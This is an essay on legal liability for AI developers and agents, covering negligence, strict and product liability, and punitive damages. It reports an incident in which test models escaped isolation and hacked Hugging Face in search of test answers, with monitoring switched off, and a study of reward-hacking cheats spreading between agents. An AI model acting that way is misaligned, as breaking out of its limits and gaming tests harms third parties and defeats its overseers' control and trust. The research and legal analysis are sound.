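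In another example, a lawyer truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability. While they discuss how a model should respond to depressed users, the model mentions the height of nearby bridges, and the lawyer uses that information to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should hold the developer strictly liable.

Judges can also limit liability for negligence by ruling that a defendant owed no duty. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences. Some people in the AI industry believe that developers should never be liable for misuse of a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty in many situations.

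These examples are good reasons not to make developers pay for everything people do with their models. They are weaker reasons to reject product liability, because the plaintiff has to prove a defect, and a model that teaches programming well isn't defective just because a thief learned from it.

### Two proposed changes to negligence law

The first change would widen the developer's duty. Careless developers often owe nothing when an agent causes only financial or emotional harm, which is why some scholars want to treat the agent as an employee. Ramakrishnan would instead require developers to take care not to release agents that commit what would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A shopper defrauded by a sales agent could then sue the agent's developer.

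The shopper would still have to prove that the developer was careless, so this version is easier on developers than employer-style liability, under which even the most careful company pays for a fraud. It also leaves out honest mistakes, such as when an agent misreads a price and loses a customer's savings. Ramakrishnan suggests a second version that might cover some of these mistakes, under which developers would have to take care not to cause financial or emotional harm by releasing models that violate clear expectations of safety.

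The first version can require judgments about intent, since a false statement usually isn't fraud unless the speaker knows it is false. Ayres and Balkin, who regard AI systems as risky agents without intentions, prefer to ask whether the people who designed and used the system took reasonable care. That avoids arguments about what software intends, but it doesn't settle which financial losses a developer should have to pay for.

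Ramakrishnan's second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot assures a psychotic user that his mother is plotting against him, and he kills her. Her family could probably find evidence that the developer was careless, but finding it would be expensive. In the settlement model used earlier, a plaintiff will accept no less than the expected award minus the cost of a trial. With an even chance of winning $1 million and trial costs of $400,000, the family would settle for just over $100,000. If the costs fell to $100,000, it would hold out for at least $400,000. If the damages were only $500,000 and the costs stayed at $400,000, the family would lose money on average by going to trial.

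Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself when a model has clearly malfunctioned. The jury could find for the family without any other evidence of carelessness, but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction in several ways:

- behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a person
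- behaviour that violates society's clear and specific expectations of safety
- behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had

If the refill agent sends the wrong sedative by mistake, it hasn't malfunctioned under the first definition, because a mistake isn't an intentional wrong. It probably has under the second. Without the last part of the third definition, a developer could keep errors from counting as malfunctions by giving its agent only vague instructions.

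The proposal would help victims of AI as *res ipsa loquitur* helped Gladys Escola, by letting juries infer negligence without proof of a specific careless act. If juries ignore developers' evidence of care, the proposal is open to the criticism Justice Traynor made in Escola's case, that this is really strict liability under the name of negligence. If juries accept that evidence, some families will get nothing even after a chatbot has behaved appallingly.

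### Professional standards and industry custom

Law professors Bryan Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), and Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), have explored holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. This could demand more of developers, because a company with no experience of building safe models would have to match the skill of experienced ones.

Courts have traditionally deferred to medical custom, but that deference seems harder to justify for AI. Doctors have licensing boards and long experience of which treatments work. A handful of companies build the leading AI models, and their methods change quickly. If all of them skipped the same precaution, a court that deferred to custom would have to find the omission reasonable.

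Courts don't defer to custom in most other fields. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had warned of it, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug companies didn't supply receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Receivers were cheap and useful, and Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. Following custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it.

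Courts treat technical standards in much the same way. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms and finds that following a standard almost never settles a case for the defendant, and that breaking one is rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. A standard's weight depends on what it is offered to prove, whether it covers this defendant and this danger, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. Following a standard for protecting patients' data, for example, would be little evidence that the refill agent checks properly for drug interactions.

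AI standards may carry even less weight than most. Standards usually develop after an industry has learned from years of accidents, but organisations are writing AI standards before that experience exists. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to use them mainly to support expert testimony, not as safe harbours. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets certain official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. That presumption is about regulation, so it shouldn't stop a victim from suing for compensation.

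### Objections to relying on the developer's care

The developer holds most of the evidence. Its training records, test results and internal messages show what it knew and what it decided to skip, while a victim may have only the agent's output. Courts can order companies to disclose documents, but the plaintiff still has to know what to ask for and pay someone who can understand it. The malfunction inference would help with obvious failures, but it would help less when a patient's refill agent missed a rare drug interaction, because that may not look like a malfunction.

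Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that runs a test and finds a problem creates evidence against itself. If it never tests, it may still be careless, but the plaintiff has to show what the missing test would have found. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious weaknesses of relying on lawsuits, and concludes that government bodies or independent experts need to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

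A careful process can still produce a dangerous agent, because nobody can yet test a model in every situation where it will be used. Negligence law then leaves the victim to bear the loss, whereas strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a cracked bottle even if it took reasonable care.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to isolate the tests from the internet, but the models got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and then into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No person told them to break in. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, though a version of GPT-5.6 Sol also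 took part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It didn't yet know whose model was responsible, so it didn't know whom it could sue. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

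OpenAI's own account contains much of the evidence that a plaintiff would want:

- An internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.
- OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run the system on these tests.
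- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that a day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted on the coding site GitHub. If that escape happened before the July tests, the danger was even easier to foresee.

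OpenAI has some defences. It had tested the isolated environment, and the models escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI (2026) also explained in July that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

That reason doesn't excuse the missing monitoring. A monitor can alert staff without making the model less capable, so OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the results. The company already had the system, and the cost of running it was probably small compared with the harm an escaped hacking model could do.

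Proving that monitoring would have prevented the break-in is harder. OpenAI estimates that its system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But the estimate is for the version OpenAI was using in August, after it had studied the incident, and the earlier version might have done worse. The argument from the missed warnings in May doesn't depend on that estimate, because the right people could have stopped the tests if they had understood the warnings.

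OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. A plaintiff could probably use this requirement, like a patch to a product, only to show that monitoring was feasible.

### The incident under each standard

| Standard | Likely result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American product liability | Probably doesn't apply | OpenAI never sold or released the main model |
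| The EU directive | No claim for Hugging Face | It compensates people, not companies |
| Consumer expectations, if product law applied | Probably defective, if outsiders' expectations count | Nobody expects one company's test to break into another company |
| Risk-utility, if product law applied | Probably defective | Monitoring was available and wouldn't have spoiled the test |
| A careful person, judged act by act | Failed | A human tester who did this could face prosecution |
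| Error rate compared with people | No clear answer | There is no useful human baseline |
| Employer's liability, if extended to software | OpenAI probably pays | The agents were mostly trying to finish the task it gave them |
| Developer negligence | Probably careless, but the duty is uncertain | Hugging Face seems to have lost mainly time and money |

Employer's liability would be the simplest route for Hugging Face. OpenAI built the agents and put them to work, so there would be no dispute over which company was the employer. OpenAI might reply that some agents abandoned their tasks to pursue goals they picked up from other agents. That resembles an employee's frolic, but the agents still seem to have spent most of their effort trying to pass the test.

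The main difficulty in a negligence claim would be proving that the developer owed Hugging Face a duty of care, rather than proving carelessness. Nobody was physically hurt, and most of Hugging Face's losses seem to have been repairs and staff time. A court might treat the compromised servers as damaged property. If it didn't, the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses from a careless stranger could apply.

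Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help here, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it. Read literally, the proposal covers *releasing* such agents, and OpenAI never released this one. But Ramakrishnan also wants negligence law to cover models that companies use internally, so the duty should presumably extend to running a dangerous agent. The malfunction inference would add little, since OpenAI has already published much about what went wrong. If its report helped plaintiffs win, though, the next company with an incident like this might publish less.

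### The lawsuits

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than Hugging Face, is testing these theories in court. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law and brings the case under the state's unfair-competition law. LASST alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and doesn't ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

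Hugging Face isn't a party, so LASST has to show that it has enough of a stake to sue. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

LASST may also have to prove what OpenAI knew. The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access or causes it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The late-May observations partly support this, but knowing that agents had reached the internet isn't the same as knowing that they would attack another company.

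California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy helps LASST, but it doesn't prove knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* could also help, although that case was about a federal law. On that reasoning, OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's systems, because it was running the agents.

The case had no reported ruling by early December. Even if LASST wins, the court may say little about negligence, because the anti-hacking claim doesn't depend on what a careful developer would have done.

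LASST's lawyers are also working on a broader case, in which four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November under the same unfair-competition law. The groups want to halt further development of AI, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that companies later investigated thousands of other incidents in which models acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Like LASST's own suit, the complaint seeks court orders rather than damages.

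## Do the reasons for strict product liability apply to AI agents?

Most of the reasons for strict product liability apply to AI agents, especially specialised ones like the refill agent. But they are reasons to make developers pay for accidents, which is different from requiring agents to be safer than people. In the refill example, strict liability moves $3 million a year from patients to the developer without changing how safe the agent is. Catastrophes are a separate problem because the developer might be unable to pay for the harm.

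### The argument for a higher safety bar

The argument has four steps:

1. Product law holds manufacturers liable without fault because they know more than their victims, can prevent harm more cheaply, can spread losses through prices and decide how much to sell, and because one bad design can harm many people.
2. All of this is also true of companies that develop AI agents.
3. Developers should therefore be liable without fault for the harm their agents cause.
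4. The law should therefore hold agents to a higher safety bar than people doing the same work.

The first step exaggerates how strict product law is, since most American courts judge designs by a test close to negligence. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010) calls the word "strict" misleading because a seller is liable only if the product is defective. Still, if the reasons for strict liability are good, they could justify stricter law for AI agents than for most products today.

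### Who knows about the danger?

A developer usually knows far more than a victim about how its agent works and fails. In a statement to the US Senate, *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) adds that victims often can't tell which of the companies behind an AI system was responsible. In a negligence case, the victim still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. If the developer were liable for all the harm its agent caused, the victim would only have to show that the agent caused the injury.

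Courts can also help victims without giving up negligence. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, and points out that judges already require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a mistaken prescription, Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. By that reasoning, a developer that carelessly skipped a test for dosage errors could be liable for an overdose even if nobody could prove that the test would have caught the error.

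The public may also learn more from negligence cases, because plaintiffs have to investigate what the company did. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to look for such evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that much information would be lost, since evidence of bad conduct can still increase the damages, and thinks it may be unfair to make a victim with a good claim bear the burden of informing the public.

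### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Arnold argues that leading developers are best placed to find dangerous abilities and secure their models, while smaller companies that use the models have less control and less money. Arnold's argument holds for Fix A, which only the refill agent's developer can install.

But sometimes the user can prevent the harm more easily than the developer can. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that gets a copy of a model, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. Making the developer pay would do little to improve the university's work, and might lead the developer to stop sharing its models. Courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component liable for someone else's defective product, partly because the maker could hardly insure against every possible use. That reason applies even more to a general-purpose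 model, which has more possible uses than a valve or a pump.

Users who know the risks are in a similar position. If the developer warns a pharmacy chain not to use the agent for patients with kidney disease and the chain uses it for them anyway, the chain could most easily have prevented the harm, which is a good reason for it to pay some or all of the damages. It isn't a reason to excuse the developer when the agent misreads a label, because neither the patient nor the chain could easily have prevented that.

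### Can developers spread the losses?

With Fix A, the refill agent still causes $3 million of harm a year, or 30 cents a refill. If the law leaves that loss with the victims, three people bear $1 million each. If the developer has to pay, it can raise its price by 30 cents a refill. Customers then in effect buy insurance with each refill, as the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains for products in general.

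Polinsky and Shavell object in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that this is a very expensive way to buy insurance. For each dollar that victims receive through the liability system, the two sides spend on average more than a dollar on legal expenses. At that rate, getting $3 million to the injured patients would take at least another $3 million in legal expenses. Many patients would have had health insurance anyway. The price also includes cover for pain and suffering, which people don't ordinarily choose to insure against.

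Polinsky and Shavell go much further and doubt that product liability is worth having at all for many widely sold products. Manufacturers already fear losing customers, and regulators already set safety rules. Researchers have studied only a few such products, and they found no measurable increase in safety from liability.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this evidence is "surprisingly scant" and that hardly any area of law could prove its value by such a test. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and ignore the principle that people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer to account. They concede that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but see these problems as a reason to reform it.

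For AI agents, Goldberg and Zipursky seem to have the better case, mainly because of conditions that Polinsky and Shavell place on their own argument. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability are strongest where regulation and market pressure are strong. The United States has little regulation of AI, and market pressure may be weak because a patient may never learn which company's agent chose the pills. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere. The pedestrian hit by a drowsy patient is in the same position as the fishermen.

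In any case, their argument doesn't help much in choosing between negligence and strict liability because, as Goldberg and Zipursky point out, it also counts against ordinary negligence claims over products. Strict liability might even reduce the legal expenses of each case, since the two sides would have less to dispute, though more people would probably sue.

### How much people use the agent

In negligence cases, courts consider how carefully people do something but rarely how often they do it. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the trip negligent if the driver drove carefully. A driver who had to pay for every accident he caused, even when driving carefully, would take the longer route only if the view was worth the extra risk. Shavell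 made the classic version of this argument for strict liability in 1980.

The argument is easy to write down. Let v be what a refill is worth to a customer beyond its ordinary running costs, c the cost of the safety measures and h the expected harm that remains. The refill is worth providing only if

v > c + h

Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, so its price doesn't include h and customers buy whenever v > c. With Fix A, c is 10 cents and h is 30 cents. A refill worth 25 cents, perhaps an automatic one that the patient barely needs, goes ahead under negligence even though it costs society 15 cents more than it is worth. Under strict liability the price includes all 40 cents, and the customer does without. (If the customer would otherwise go to a pharmacist, the higher price could backfire, since pharmacists cause more injuries.)

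The law professor Gabriel Weil sees a similar gap in the law on advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that a plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and that declining to build the system doesn't count as one.

Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.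 The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan seems right about the decision to release a model. But Shavell's argument still holds for the amount of use, because no jury is going to find that the refill agent should have handled 8 million refills instead of 10 million.

### Benefits that the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers can't charge for all the good their models do. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer earns the developer 1 cent, is worth another 10 cents to the public and causes 4 cents of expected harm, because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. The answers are well worth giving, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 3 cents on each one and would probably train the model to refuse.

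Shavell and Weil would answer that the government should subsidise activities with large public benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the model's behaviour. A developer with a large yearly grant would still lose 3 cents on every answer, so the government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, which it is poorly equipped to do.

This objection is serious for general-purpose models but weaker for the refill agent, because patients and pharmacies pay for most of its benefit. It is also weaker for rules that apply only when a model clearly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for extreme malfunctions, such as encouraging a user's psychotic delusions, because such malfunctions are strong evidence of carelessness anyway.

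Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that no single rule will work for all AI. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others.

### One flaw in every copy

A recurring error in the refill agent can injure people at every pharmacy that uses it, while a pharmacist's bad habit harms only that pharmacist's customers. This difference looks like the best reason for treating agents more strictly than people.

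But negligence law already takes the difference into account. Suppose an extra check would cost $500,000 to write and would prevent $2,000 of expected harm a year at each pharmacy. A single pharmacy could reasonably do without it. A developer whose agent works in 1,000 pharmacies would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year, so omitting the check is careless under the Hand formula. The developer must do more than the pharmacy, though both face the same standard of reasonable care. Copying also makes repairs easier, since one update can correct every copy.

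The harder problem is that all copies of an agent can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each have an independent 1% chance of a disastrous year that causes $1 million of harm. Together they cause an average of $10 million a year, and the total won't vary much. If one agent runs all 1,000 and has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere, the average is the same, but in a bad year the loss is $1 billion, which could easily bankrupt the developer.

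Mistakes may also spread between agents after release. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheats helped but didn't stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still copied it.

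Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

A developer that tests each agent alone could therefore miss a serious problem. If refill agents shared a record of approved work, an agent that skipped a safety check might lead the others to skip it too. But Vaid tested only programming and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating didn't always last either. No agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

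The differences between models suggest that developers can do something about the problem, so a careful developer should probably test its agents in groups from now on. The deployer's instructions also matter. When agents were told in a single sentence that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 without that sentence. A deployer might well write such a sentence in practice, and could then prevent the harm more easily than the developer.

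### What strict liability would change in the refill example

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its fixes and for every injury that remains. Its total cost is $8 million a year with no fix, $4 million with Fix A and $7 million with both fixes, so it chooses Fix A. It also chooses Fix A under the risk-utility test, because that fix costs $1 million and protects the developer from lawsuits over the design.

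| With Fix A | Risk-utility test | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injuries a year | 3 | 3 |
| What the developer spends on the fix | $1 million | $1 million |
| What the developer pays injured patients | Nothing | $3 million |
| What injured patients bear themselves | $3 million | Nothing |
| Cost to the developer per refill | 10 cents | 40 cents |

People may use the agent less because of the higher price, and it would then cause fewer injuries, but each refill would be no safer than before.

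So the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. A law that actually set a higher standard might allow only 2 injuries in 10 million refills. The developer would then need Fix B, which costs $4 million a year and prevents $1 million of harm. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to adopt it. Conversely, a regulator could require Fix B without making the developer liable for the two injuries that still happened, so those patients would get nothing.

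A developer that must pay for every injury is, in one sense, held to a standard of perfection, since no level of safety exempts it from paying. But it can keep causing 3 injuries a year as long as it pays for them, so liability is more like a charge for injuries than a ban on them.

Strict liability can still improve safety where negligence law works badly. Suppose carelessness is so hard to prove that only one in ten injured patients would win. Under negligence, a developer that installed neither fix would expect to pay $800,000 a year. That is less than the cost of Fix A, so the developer would leave Fix A out. Strict liability would make it install Fix A, if patients could prove what had injured them. Strict liability also gives the developer more reason to look for a cheaper version of Fix B, because each injury prevented saves the developer $1 million.

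These benefits aren't specific to AI. A large pharmacy chain also knows more than its patients, can spread losses through prices, and decides how many refills to sell. If those are good reasons for strict liability, they are also good reasons to make the chain pay for all its pharmacists' mistakes, careless or not. The law already makes employers pay for their employees' careless mistakes. The reasons therefore support the same standard for the agent and the pharmacists at least as much as they support a stricter one for the agent.

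### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law has a form of strict liability that requires neither carelessness nor a defect. If rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits you, or the neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil uses these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* to argue that the same rule should apply to the most advanced AI.

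The rule covers unusual activities that foreseeably put other people in serious physical danger even when everyone is careful. Blasting qualifies because nobody can completely control where the debris lands. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's proposal, argues that a model that could help someone make a bioweapon creates this kind of risk. Arnold recommended that Congress make developers strictly liable for harm from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure.

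Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would extend the rule to AI developers on their own. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and have refused to apply it to gun sales. Under the latest restatement, an activity in common use can't qualify, and powerful models may soon be common.

A legislature could ignore those limits, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid without help presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if it can find weaknesses in complicated software, or only in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each ability creates and what justifies releasing a model that has it, which is what courts already ask in negligence cases. A model that helps attackers might help defenders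 more, and that benefit wouldn't count under strict liability.

The refill agent wouldn't come close to qualifying. Its remaining risk is small, and it is lower than the risk from pharmacists.

### Weil's punitive damages

Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it, or one that leaves nobody to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident related to the larger danger, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

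*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, sets the goal that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified version, let q be the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do and p the chance of a related smaller accident. The punitive damages after the smaller accident would be

D = q × H ÷ p

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If a related smaller accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the developer would pay $10 billion in punitive damages when it happened. The developer's expected payment would then be $1 billion, equal to the catastrophe's expected harm.

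Under the formula, damages rise to $1 trillion if the chance of the smaller accident is only 1 in 1,000, and few companies could pay that. Weil accepts that the system wouldn't work well if these smaller accidents are rare, or if developers expect them to be. A developer might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, so Weil would give heavy weight to whether the same precautions reduce both risks.

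Current law is far from this. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and also proposes requiring developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer, which might be more cautious than the developer, to cover a model before training or releasing it.

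### When the developer can't pay

A company that is already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether it does even more damage. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes strict liability worse than negligence for catastrophic risks, and gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The last two columns add the cost of the programme to the expected harm, and to what the developer would expect to lose under strict liability:

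| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one, because the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

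Under negligence, a developer that takes enough care owes nothing, so it has more to gain from being careful than it does under strict liability. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then argue for better safety practices as protection against bankruptcy, which they couldn't do under strict liability.

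This is a good argument against relying on strict liability for catastrophes, but on the same numbers, negligence isn't enough either. If the court demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability that would cost it only $60 million. A purely self-interested developer would choose the basic programme and risk being held liable. Weil's insurance requirement could help, because an insurer able to cover more of the loss would have reason to prevent more of it. But no insurer could cover the worst disasters, so much of the prevention would probably have to come from regulation.

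### Reasons not to look for danger

Under negligence, a developer that looks for danger creates evidence against itself. Strict liability might seem to solve this, since the developer's liability no longer depends on what it knew.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of bad conduct can still lead to punitive damages or persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Evidence about what caused an injury also becomes more valuable to plaintiffs, because the company must pay for every injury they can trace to it, even if it was careful.

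Strict liability could encourage developers to choose riskier ways of releasing a model. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, victims of a cyberattack may be able to use its logs to prove that the criminal used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used. Publishing is riskier, but under strict liability it could save the developer money. Under negligence, the developer would at least risk a jury finding the choice unreasonable. Arnold warns of a similar problem if developers are liable only for stolen models, because a model whose weights are already public can't be stolen.

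But strict liability also gives developers a reason to investigate. Once the refill agent has Fix A, its developer has little to gain under negligence from finding out why 3 patients a year still get hurt. Under strict liability, finding a cheap way to protect one of them would save it $1 million a year. It would probably look harder for faults it could fix quietly than for faults it couldn't.

The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the second kind of research even less attractive, because they depend on how likely a catastrophe was, and the developer's own studies may be the best evidence of that. A developer that discovered its model was ten times more dangerous than everyone believed could face punitive damages ten times as large. Insurers could counter this by refusing to cover any model until they had seen thorough test results.

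## What a higher bar costs when the alternative is a human

A stricter safety bar for AI agents can cause more injuries than it prevents if it keeps people doing work that agents would do more safely. The best real-world evidence is that Waymo's self-driving cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. The risk of added injuries comes mainly from rules that ban or delay agents, and much less from rules that make companies pay for injuries. In surveys, people demand more safety from machines than from other people, and only some of their reasons are good.

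### The trade-off in the refill example

The refill agent with Fix A causes 0.3 serious injuries per million refills, and pharmacists cause 2. A rule that sends refills back to pharmacists therefore adds 1.7 serious injuries per million refills.

Suppose a regulator also requires Fix B, which lowers the agent's rate to 0.2. Fix B adds 40 cents to the cost of a refill, so some pharmacies go back to using people. If s is the share of refills that go back, the number of injuries per million refills is

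0.2 × (1 − s) + 2 × s

This is more than the original 0.3 if s is above about 5.6%. The regulator's rule therefore backfires if it drives away more than one refill in 18.

Delay can do even more harm. If Fix B doesn't exist yet and the regulator bans the agent for a year while the developer builds it, patients suffer 17 extra injuries that year. Fix B then prevents one injury a year, so the ban takes 17 years to make up for those injuries. It never does if the developer could have released the agent with Fix A and added Fix B later.

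Strict liability has a smaller effect. It adds 30 cents to the cost of a refill, while a pharmacy that has to pay for its pharmacists' careless mistakes could owe up to $2 a refill. If the developer and the pharmacy each have to pay for the injuries they cause, the pharmacy has little reason to go back to human pharmacists. It has more reason to do so if the developer pays for every injury and the pharmacy pays for few, perhaps because patients can't prove that a pharmacist was careless.

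Alicia Lai makes a broader version of the objection in The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies*. Lai calls some AI mistakes "efficient errors", for example because the AI learns from the mistakes or still outperforms people, and argues that strict liability stifles innovation by penalising them. Abbott's case for weaker liability and Geistfeld's "perfection tax" reflect similar worries. But even when an error is worth tolerating, it can still be right to compensate the victim. Lai also thinks negligence is too hard for victims to prove, and would instead turn each AI system into a limited liability company with compulsory insurance.

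### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The first large model of this trade-off was *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how many people adopted them and how fast they improved (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

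Allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly every scenario in the short term and in every scenario in the long term. The difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

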